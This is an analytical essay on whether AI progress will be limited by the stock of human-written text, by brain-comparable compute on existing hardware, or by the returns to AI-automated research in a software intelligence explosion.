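Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (June 2024), the newest full estimate of the supply, puts the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This includes only text good enough for training, and the figure was raised two- to fivefold because models can train on the same text more than once. Without that adjustment, the stock would be about 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

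Epoch AI gave an 80% chance that developers would fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how much data they use to train a model of a given size. At 5 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the stock would run out in 2027, and at 100 times it would have run out in 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on about 670 tokens per active parameter, more than 30 times the usual ratio, though the comparison is loose because the model uses only some of its parameters at once.

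In 2022 the same group wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It later raised its estimate of how much text is available because other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can work better than curated collections, and that models can usefully train on the same text several times.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha et al., 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% each year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If developers divide compute between model size and data as Hoffmann and colleagues advise, fourfold compute calls for twice the data. A developer that uses 33 trillion tokens now would then need 300 trillion in a little over three years, and one that already uses 100 trillion would need that many in about a year and a half. Pew Research Center also cites a 2026 study that used the Internet Archive and estimated that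 about 35% of newly published web material is AI-written.

Progress could continue after the text ran out, because developers could keep training larger models on the same data. Epoch AI estimates that this would allow up to another hundredfold increase in compute before the gains level off. The calculation above gives a similar figure, with sevenfold data corresponding to about 50-fold compute. The stock also excludes images, video, private messages and AI-generated text. Epoch AI thought developers were unlikely to use private messages at scale, for legal reasons and because competing companies hold them.

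### Learning more from the same text

Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how good a model could get with fixed data and unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to match Patel's figure for a human childhood. The standard approach is to train on the same text repeatedly and use larger models. Both helped at first, then made results worse as the models began to memorize the text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss from this approach was 3.75.

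The main remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so discourages memorization. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. Loss then fell steadily with size, following

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is the number of parameters in billions. No single model trained this way could get below 3.43, however large.

To build ensembles, the team trained several models on the same text, varying only the random starting point and the order of the data, and averaged their predictions. Three models with 300 million parameters each reached a loss below 3.43, the limit for one infinitely large model. This may be because each model tends to settle on one of several useful patterns in the data, and different models settle on different ones. Ensemble members did best with twice as many passes over the data and half the weight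 decay as a single model, so each could memorize somewhat more than would be good for a model working alone. The team estimated that unlimited models of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.17, which the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match.

The 5.17 figure is an extrapolated limit. The best ensemble the team trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, was equivalent to having 3.75 times as much data. Training it took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP if each model made 16 passes over the data, as the team's rule for ensembles implies. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute needed to follow Hoffmann's advice for 200 million tokens. The team found similar savings with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but DeepSeek's corpus is about 20,000 times larger. If a fivefold saving held at full scale, it would delay the exhaustion of public text by a little over two years, assuming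 demand doubles annually.

A larger figure, 17.5, comes from mathematics. The team further trained Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, making repeated passes over the text and combining eight models. The ensemble averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But the 73-billion-token run used settings from an earlier study. Processing less data between parameter updates was alone enough to raise the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, so better settings might have improved the larger run too. The 17.5 figure therefore probably overstates what the new methods contributed.

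An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one. To avoid this, the team had an ensemble generate new text and trained a single 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. Surprisingly, a model trained on the output of another model of the same size could surpass that model. Earlier studies had found that models deteriorate when they train on text from other models, but mixing in the original text prevented this.

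### Smaller gains and a contest

In 2026, Xu and colleagues added to these results by supplementing normal training with an exercise in which the model predicted text while random words in the input were hidden. On top of strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times the data. They also cast doubt on diffusion models, a rival approach in which models learn by filling in hidden words throughout a passage. With ordinary weight decay, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and a standard model 3.88. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from poor settings for the standard model.

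In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the Stanford group also had a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each document up to 32 times. This helped as much as having 1.48 times as much data. Joining all versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next raised it to 1.80. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the gain may come from its knowledge passing to the new model.

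Nobody has tested whether the gains of 5.17, 1.3 and 1.8 multiply, but if they did, the total would be about 12-fold. That would matter a great deal to a company short of text, but it is tiny compared with a gap of 165,000.

The BabyLM Challenge, a contest that began in 2023, tests learning on a human scale. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), entrants may use at most 10 million or 100 million words and make ten passes over them, with no limit on compute. The larger limit is about half the number of words Patel thinks a person hears and reads by adulthood. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word category was trained to fill in hidden words, and the choice of which words to hide changed during training. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new category for English, Dutch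 and Chinese. But as *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes, the contest concentrates on grammar, so a winning model may judge sentences well and still be unable to do an adult's analytic work.

### New information and reused information

Some methods only get more out of existing text, while others add information that the text did not contain.

| Method | Source of the information | Does it add anything new? |
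|---|---|---|
| Filtering | The better part of the existing text | No |
| Repeated passes, weight decay, ensembles | The existing text | No |
| Rewriting by a model trained on the same text | The existing text in other words | No |
| Distillation, or rewriting by a stronger model | Whatever the other model learned from | Only for the student |
| Work commissioned from experts | Knowledge that people had not written down | Yes |
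| Reinforcement learning with a checker | The checker's verdicts | Yes, on tasks it can check |

Reused information can still be valuable, because a model doesn't extract everything from a text on one reading. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 5 billion tokens and had it rewrite them as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, and mathematical explanations. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained on the originals alone. The rewriter had learned to follow instructions from only 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model, so little outside knowledge could have entered. The best share of rewrites in the mixture grew with compute, from 13% to 71%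 for the largest model.

It is disputed whether this will work for much larger models. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, replaced the data term in Hoffmann's formula with

B/(D + ηD′)ᵝ

where D′ is the number of repeated or rewritten tokens and η is the value of each compared with a fresh one. They found that η falls as more such tokens are added, and falls faster for larger models. By their fitted formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, endless repetition is worth at most four extra copies of the data for a model with 600 million parameters. For 3 billion parameters it is worth two copies, and for 50 billion about two-thirds of one. They project that rewriting stops helping at around 7 billion parameters, but they tested nothing above 600 million.

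Roberts and colleagues found that a 22-billion-parameter model did better when 32% of its data was rewritten. It beat the model that did the rewriting on 10 of 16 kinds of text with a tenth of the training compute, though it was slightly worse on average. This evidence is weaker than it appears, because the model had plenty of original text and the rewriter had trained on much more code than that text contained. A third of the average improvement came from code alone, and the rewrites made no difference on one standard sample of English web pages. The smaller experiments are more relevant to a developer that has run out of text, and they favor rewriting.

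Reinforcement learning is different because a checker can confirm an answer that nobody has written down. Patel describes it as a way of making synthetic data, in which a developer uses compute to generate many attempts and trains the model on the ones that pass. A proof follows from known axioms, but finding it still gives the model something that was not in its training text.

The supply is limited by how often the model succeeds. If it passes with probability p, the average information in one verdict, in bits, is

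H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Checking whether a model's attempt passed or failed provides an average of 1 bit of information when half the attempts succeed and about 0.01 bits when one in a thousand does. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from the checker, which is why Patel thinks developers need so many expert demonstrations first. A strategy memo, unlike a proof or a program, can take months to judge, and by then other events have affected the outcome.

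### How a model can surpass its authors

A model trained to predict human writing could exceed human ability. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, an astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s without discovering the laws behind them. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it learned how Mars moves. It could learn this even though Brahe never knew the laws, because the positions he recorded followed them.

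This shows that a model can in principle surpass the people who wrote its training data, but it can also predict well without having found the underlying law. The essay mentions experiments in which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can memorize many approximate rules that work on familiar cases but fail on new ones.

Models can also surpass people by making fewer mistakes. If five experts each answer a question correctly 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time. A model that learns what many authors have in common can gain accuracy in a similar way, though it will also learn any mistake that most of them share. AlphaGo was trained on human games of Go and then improved beyond the best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger still. However, Go has exact rules and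 a definite winner, so a computer could generate and score as many games as the training required.

### Data beyond the human level

According to Forethought's essay, a shortage of data would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it. In such an explosion, AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while hardware stays roughly fixed. Forethought considers the amount of data the least serious problem, because better software by definition needs less compute and data for the same ability, and researchers can reuse a dataset in every experiment.

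Getting data of high enough quality is harder than getting enough of it. Once AI is better than the experts whom developers now pay for demonstrations, it can't improve by copying them. AI systems will have to produce better examples themselves, by thinking for longer or by setting problems whose answers they can check. Forethought also expects a "paradigm tax" when an AI system invents a replacement for the Transformer. Current models work so well with the Transformer partly because people have written millions of explanations and programs about it. Its replacement will start with only a handful of papers, which is too few for models that need many examples to learn a new idea.

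Forethought argues that these handicaps apply about equally to each later advance. Suppose three successive advances would otherwise take 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But if the handicap compounds, so that the second takes 2.25 times as long and the third about 3.4 times, each takes about 18 months and progress no longer accelerates. The handicap might compound if human writing became less relevant with each invention. Forethought expects it to shrink instead once AI systems learn well enough not to need a large library, and would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the process.

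A second objection is that better data may have produced much of the measured efficiency gain, in which case extending the trend assumes that data will keep improving as easily as before. Forethought concedes that this would make its own earlier forecasts too aggressive. It replies that data in many fields is already close to the level of top experts, and that if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. It also concedes that a lack of data could significantly delay when AI first matches human AI researchers, since few records exist of how researchers choose what to try.

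The last step is for AI to learn other people's jobs. Forethought's argument relies on the distinction between a trained model and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's training method works for both games. Likewise, human learning evolved for hunting but also works for physics. An efficient training method found in a data center could therefore work for ordinary jobs. These examples are encouraging but selective. AlphaZero also learned from an enormous number of games in perfect simulations, and accounting and law have no such simulations.

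If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI systems would have more than 300 years of experience of each job. That is about 100 times as long as a three-year apprenticeship, so the plan works only if AI systems can learn a job from no more than about 100 times the experience a person needs. Employers may also refuse, because the data sets them apart from competitors. Forethought suggests that an AI company could train a separate model for each employer and promise not to use it elsewhere. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

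## Is the existing hardware enough?

The world's existing chips could probably run AI systems that do whole jobs unaided, the version of the "most humans" standard that AI has clearly not met. Nobody knows whether those chips could train such a system, because that depends mostly on how good the training method is.

Running a model takes far less computing than training it. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) gives the example of an image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times more. The difference is larger for language models. Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took as much arithmetic as writing 100 trillion tokens with it. At two operations per active parameter, the model needs about 10¹¹ FLOP to write a token. Writing ten tokens a second, faster than anyone types, takes about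 10¹² FLOP/s, a thousandth of the peak speed of one H100 chip.

### How much computing does a brain do?

The human brain is the only known system that can do every job people do, so researchers have used it to guess how much computing power such a system needs. Carlsmith, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating this.

He gives the most weight to the first method, which estimates the computation needed to reproduce what the brain's parts do. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to each other, and a typical neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

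A second method starts with the computing power needed to imitate a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith trusts this method less, because the imitation is incomplete and the rest of the brain may work differently. The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Converting this limit into FLOP requires assuming how many bits the brain erases for each useful operation. The last method, which Carlsmith only sketches, starts from how much information neurons can send one another.

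Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These are the personal judgments of someone trained in philosophy, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low numbers. The 10¹⁵ figure is an estimate of what would be enough, and a clever program might need less because it wouldn't have to work the way a brain does.

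### A lifetime of computing on the machines of 2026

A person aged 32 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the brain's computing over that time comes to

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a small training run by current standards. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times as much. The Grok 4 run took an estimated 246 million hours of H100 time and cost about $490 million, though Epoch worked from vague company statements. Other developers may have done larger runs since without publishing the figures.

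Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes the data center with the most computing capacity in 2026, a site in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI. Its chips are equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s and can do 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second at 8-bit precision, or about half that at the 16-bit precision common in training. The table assumes 16-bit precision, and its last column also assumes that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed.

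| Brain's computing (FLOP/s) | H100s with the same peak speed | FLOP over 10⁹ seconds | Time on all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 0.01 | 10²² | 23 seconds |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10²⁴ | 38 minutes |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 10²⁶ | 2.6 days |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 10³⁰ | 72 years |

Over most of Carlsmith's range, a single site could do a lifetime's worth of arithmetic in less than a week. This would be out of reach only at the high end, which he considers unlikely.

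However, no developer has all of Colossus 2 to itself for long. Its owner shares it with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and a data center can run many workloads at once, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If one developer had the whole site for 100 days, it could do about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the Grok 4 run. Chips are also spread among many owners. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, across research, training and serving users, and that the five developers with the most computing probably used less than half.

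According to Epoch AI, the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, slower than the 5-fold growth in frontier training compute. Developers can sustain the 5-fold rate only by taking a larger share of each site, joining several sites together or training for longer, and all three have limits.

### Why the comparison doesn't settle the matter

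Developers have already trained many models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about ten times that much and still cannot do most people's jobs, and stronger models can't either. *Our latest work*, a list of Epoch AI's research, includes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its capabilities index.

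The lifetime sum is therefore better evidence about training methods than about chips. If the brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP did not produce a system that could do whole jobs, then the methods used for Grok 4 were at least 500 times less efficient than a brain at learning what those jobs require. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the gap could be as small as fivefold. Some of the extra computing went into learning facts from far more fields than any person knows, but a company that wants an accountant has little use for that breadth.

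The sum also starts at birth, so it leaves out the long evolution of the brain's design. Developers might find an equally good design with little computation, through insight or by studying brains, or they might need an enormous number of trial runs. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors forecast, which drew on Carlsmith's numbers, includes much larger totals for this reason.

Memory and communication between chips can also limit a computer. Carlsmith assumes that they never do, though he notes that in practice they often do. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who simulated a brain-sized network, could not store its 10,000 terabytes of connection strengths and had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every time step. Storing them would fill the memory of about 125,000 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. At one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, they would still fill about 1,250 H100s, far more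 than the single chip needed for the arithmetic.

### How much efficiency is left to find?

If the brain is hundreds of times more efficient than current training, there is room for improvement. But developers may not be able to match the brain's efficiency by refining their current methods, and people who study AI progress disagree about how much refinement can achieve.

Byrnes sets out the disagreement in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. On one view, which he loosely associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, people who work on a machine learning problem soon get close to the best efficiency possible with the available data and hardware. Christiano wrote in 2018 that if 20 good graduate students from 1990 were given the computers, data and general software of 2017, they could plausibly have nearly matched the state of the art in three years, or 60 person-years of work.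 If he was right, mostly hardware and data had limited the field's progress.

On the opposite view, any method can be improved in a very large number of ways, which together would raise efficiency by orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to find. Dario Amodei's description of work at AI companies fits this view better. He says developers regularly find improvements, many of about 1.2-fold, some of about 2-fold, and occasionally one of 10-fold. Ten 1.2-fold improvements would multiply to about 6-fold.

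Byrnes favors the first view and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips do useful work at 60% of their peak speed. The company buys more chips, communication delays between them cut this to 40%, and its engineers then find a way to restore the 60%. The engineers might call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but anyone who adds that gain to the full value of the new chips counts it twice. Byrnes thinks such work might speed up a careless first version 20-fold, or a version that has already had many months of work 3-fold, but soon reaches a limit.

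His argument is good for this kind of engineering but weaker for efficiency as a whole. His estimate of 30% a year for core learning algorithms leaves out the Transformer, the corrected division of compute, and better data. Christiano's claim likewise takes the available data as given, and Byrnes makes an exception for shifts to an entirely different method. Most of the measured gains came from these excluded sources. An estimate of what existing chips can do should include them, because a tenfold gain from better data saves as much computation as a tenfold gain from a better algorithm. The early-ceiling view may well be true of each method separately and still be a poor guide to overall progress in the next ten years.

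### A brain in a box?

Byrnes expects a different method to replace language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that human-level AI could be trained and run with about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides. He guesses that training would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. The largest of those took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, so his guess implies roughly 10²² FLOP, a hundredth of the lifetime sum above.

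Byrnes's argument starts from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as running a mostly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The cortex is made of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. The instructions for building it fit in the genome, and the same design, unchanged, allowed people to learn to farm, do science and build rockets. So a simple and very general learning algorithm exists, but nobody yet understands it well enough to program it.

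Such an algorithm would also need little of the training data that language models depend on. Byrnes thinks language models get their power almost entirely from imitating human text, and points out that a model trained without any grammatical language would never produce it. But children who had no grammatical language to copy created Nicaraguan Sign Language. His closest AI comparison for such an algorithm is AlphaZero, which taught itself to play games.

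He thinks that once the new method did anything impressive that language models could not, it would take only about 0 to 30 more person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. By his account, AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, puts the same step at millions of person-years. He also thinks tens of thousands of groups around the world would own enough hardware. He expects such AI in "probably 5–25 years" but adds that nobody really knows.

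Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the first working version of a new method would be poor. It might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and people would run it in the huge data centers built for language models. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would use a much larger cluster to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with imitation of human text, which would make it useful sooner and make its progress more gradual. Greenblatt doubts that a method is quick to develop just because its core is simple. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, he says, yet they took many years of research.

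Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help immediately, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many separate improvements, perhaps 20, each useful by itself, and researchers might find them one at a time. Someone else replied that this may not help people who copy the finished product. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually, but a person who takes a modern one apart and copies the pieces may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place.

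Byrnes accepts that early versions would be worse. But he says few people would notice them until they did something language models couldn't, so most of the work would be done before the 0 to 30 person-years began. He also thinks imitation would get in the way, because a language model learns to repeat confusing statements that a person would question.

The cortex shows that far more efficient learning is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about how long people will take to discover how it works. The estimates of one graphics card and 30 person-years rest largely on Byrnes's own reading of neuroscience, and his essay gives no detailed defense of the compute figure. The outcome Greenblatt describes in his reply seems more likely, since developers have strong reason to try a promising method on their largest computers. Part of the essay is also out of date. It predicts that language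 models will remain ordinary research aids, like a programming library, and it cites the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that stayed unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026.

If Byrnes is nonetheless right, existing hardware is far more than enough, and no one can use language models' yearly rates of efficiency gain to predict when the discovery will come.

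### If hardware stopped improving

For people who expect gradual progress, a simple sum connects those rates to a date. Suppose that hardware is frozen at today's level and that training a system for whole jobs would take G times as much compute as it can supply. If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

t = ln G / ln g

The table uses four annual rates of efficiency gain. Anson Ho's best guess for all of training is 10-fold, and several statistical estimates are close to 3-fold. Epoch AI calculates 2.23-fold from the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, at a scale of about 10²³ FLOP. The lowest rate is Byrnes's 30% for core algorithms.

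| Yearly gain | 10-fold gap | 1,000-fold gap | Million-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years |
| 3-fold | 2 years | 6 years | 13 years |
| 2.23-fold | 3 years | 9 years | 17 years |
| 30% | 9 years | 26 years | 53 years |

Nobody has measured the gap. The 1,000-fold figure is an assumption used to illustrate the calculation. The lifetime estimate can't replace it, because it is an estimate of the compute a brain-like learner would need, not what today's methods would need. The table shows that uncertainty about the gap affects the wait about as much as uncertainty about the rate. If efficiency improves 3-fold a year, the wait ranges from 2 to 13 years, depending on the gap.

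Freezing the hardware would probably also change the rates. Most of the 2.23-fold gain depended on growing training runs, so nine years is too short unless someone finds new improvements to replace it. The 30% rate gives too long an estimate because it excludes better data, which developers could keep collecting without new chips.

Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the compute available for one training run grew at that pace while efficiency tripled annually, a 1,000-fold gap would close in about three and a half years, instead of six with efficiency gains alone.

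### Experiments need chips too

Researchers find efficiency gains by running experiments on the same chips they would like to use for training, so the gains don't arrive with time alone, as the sum assumes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The final training run is often a small part of such a budget. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments.

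Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider what would happen if the amount of hardware stayed constant. Fixed hardware would limit how many experiments researchers could run at once, and each new generation of models could still take months to train. Eth and Davidson think there are ways around both limits. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs in the past, so as efficiency improved, the same chips could run more of them and finish each one sooner.

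That works when a small experiment gives the right answer. A developer with enough hardware for one full-scale run could instead run 1,000 experiments at a thousandth of the scale. But some gains, such as the one from correcting the division of compute, appear only in large runs. If a test needs 10²⁵ FLOP to be informative, more efficient training doesn't reduce that requirement, and a developer with a fixed amount of hardware can run only a limited number of such tests.

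One reader of Byrnes's post on algorithmic progress concluded from this that software improvements alone will probably run out after fairly modest gains. Ho also takes the bottleneck seriously but considers the evidence for it shaky. Researchers might also learn to use a series of small runs to predict which methods will do well in large ones, as they already use scaling laws to predict loss. How much that would help depends partly on whether AI systems can choose better experiments than people do.

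## Can AI speed up its own efficiency gains?

AI is already speeding up research in at least one leading AI company, though outsiders can't check by how much. It is far less certain that progress could keep accelerating without more chips, as it would in a software intelligence explosion. That would require AI systems that meet the whole-job standard in AI research, and no system has met it yet.

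### The feedback loop

Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers than the last. If it takes three times as many, two researchers need 3 months to write the next six papers, and then four researchers need 4.5 months to write 18. Progress slows down although the workforce keeps growing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up.

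The general version needs two quantities. Let I be cumulative research effort, meaning all the work anyone has ever done on AI software, and let S be the efficiency of that software, both set to 1 at the start. Then

S = Iʳ

The exponent r is the returns to software research. Doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ, so it doubles efficiency if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. Twice the efficiency lets the chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the effort added each month is proportional to S:

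dI/dt = kS = kIʳ

Here k is the monthly effort at the start. If r is 1, effort and efficiency grow exponentially, with every doubling taking the same time. If r is below 1, they keep growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the solution reaches infinity at time 1/(k(r − 1)).

The change in pace follows from the same equations. Doubling S requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new work as the one before. Twice as many researchers do that work, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month, a figure Eth and Davidson chose for illustration.

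| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 10 months | 53 months |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 10 months |
| 1.4 | 18% shorter | 3.5 months | 4.8 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Even the slowest case starts with a gain of about 30-fold in a bit under a year, which Eth and Davidson guess is roughly comparable to what better software and more hardware now achieve together. The rows differ enormously only later, when the assumption of a constant r is doubtful. No amount of research can make a fixed set of chips infinitely capable, so r has to fall toward zero as software nears whatever limit exists. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to be just above the level of human researchers, since the brain seems to learn with far less computation than current training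 uses.

### Estimating r

Nobody can measure r for AI researchers yet, so analysts measure it for human ones. Over a period of steady growth,

r = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research effort)

For their crudest estimate of r, Eth and Davidson start from a study of many classes of algorithms, in which the median class became 28% more efficient each year on large problems. Employment of programmers in the United States and the number of computer science degrees both grew by around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. They urge particular caution with this estimate because nobody knows what share of those programmers worked on improving algorithms.

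Epoch AI did more careful versions for five fields. For image recognition, it measured effort by counting the distinct authors who had published papers on both computer vision and deep learning.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
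| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Image recognition is the closest of these to modern AI, and its range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes values that imply a slowdown and values that imply an explosion. The chess programs and logic solvers mostly don't use neural networks. For language models, Eth and Davidson report only a preliminary analysis by Epoch AI, which suggests a value at least as high as the one for image recognition.

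Their best guess is an r of 1 to 4. To reach it, they allow up to a doubling for improvements after pretraining and perhaps another doubling for abilities that efficiency figures miss. The first allowance relies on Anthropic's unexplained 3-fold figure for post-training, so the upper half of the range has little support.

Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, gives a reason to raise the estimates. They are based on training becoming about 3 times more efficient each year, and Ho now thinks the figure is closer to 10. That is about twice as much progress on a logarithmic scale, so r would double if research effort grew at the same pace as before. But Ho also suspects that progress has sped up in recent years, and if AI companies hired faster in those years, r may hardly have changed.

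The figures for image recognition and reinforcement learning measure gains in training efficiency, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much computing power it takes to run a model. Eth and Davidson defend using training figures as a substitute by citing OpenAI's study of image classifiers, in which training efficiency doubled every 16 months and the efficiency of running the finished model doubled every 15.

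### Did growing compute inflate r?

Scale-dependent improvements, which probably account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, complicate every estimate of this kind. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. In the example, mixture of experts saves only a factor of 1.1 at small scale, but a factor of 4 after developers scale up their training runs. An analyst looking back would credit the researchers with a 4-fold gain, though most of it came from the extra chips. During a software intelligence explosion, training runs would hardly grow, so new inventions would save much less than past ones eventually did.

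The effect on r could be severe. Because r is a ratio of growth rates, it depends on the logarithm of each gain, and the logarithm of 4 is more than 14 times the logarithm of 1.1.

Davidson accepts that the objection lowers r but thinks the correction is small, because AI companies probably measure progress from one model to the next instead of over a decade. In the example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. It calculates from the scaling curve of the 2025 methods that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. To remove the effect of the larger run, the company can train a second model with the 2026 methods and only 10²⁵ FLOP, then calculate how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match that second model.

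| Comparison | FLOP used with 2026 methods | FLOP needed with 2025 methods | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the scale of 2026 | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 3.3 |
| At the scale of 2025 | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 |

The correction is modest because the 2025 curve already includes every older invention. If mixture of experts becomes more valuable as runs grow, it improves both the old and new methods, and the effect cancels out. Only inventions from the past year can inflate the figure, and only by as much as one year's growth in compute allows.

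This is a good answer to the mistake of comparing modern models with very old ones, but it helps less with the published values of r, since the one for image recognition covers 2012 to 2022. Even a small correction matters when the estimates are so close to the threshold. In Davidson's example, moving from 3.3 to 2.5 cuts the logarithm of the gain by about a quarter, so any measured r below about 1.3 would fall below 1. Davidson stresses that the numbers are invented, and only the companies have the real ones. In the Forethought podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson and James Tillman argue for publishing them.

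Forethought notes that scale dependence can also make an explosion more likely, depending on the rest of the model. When researchers invented the Transformer, they had to wait years for training runs large enough to show its full value. A developer that already has the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could get the full value of a similar discovery at once. Ho accepts that such inventions may exist but thinks they are hard to find, because otherwise somebody would have found them by now.

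### Experiments as a limit

The loop above treats research as thinking. In practice researchers also need chips for experiments, and economic models of AI research differ mainly in how they combine the two. Ryan Greenblatt's version, which Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses, is

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

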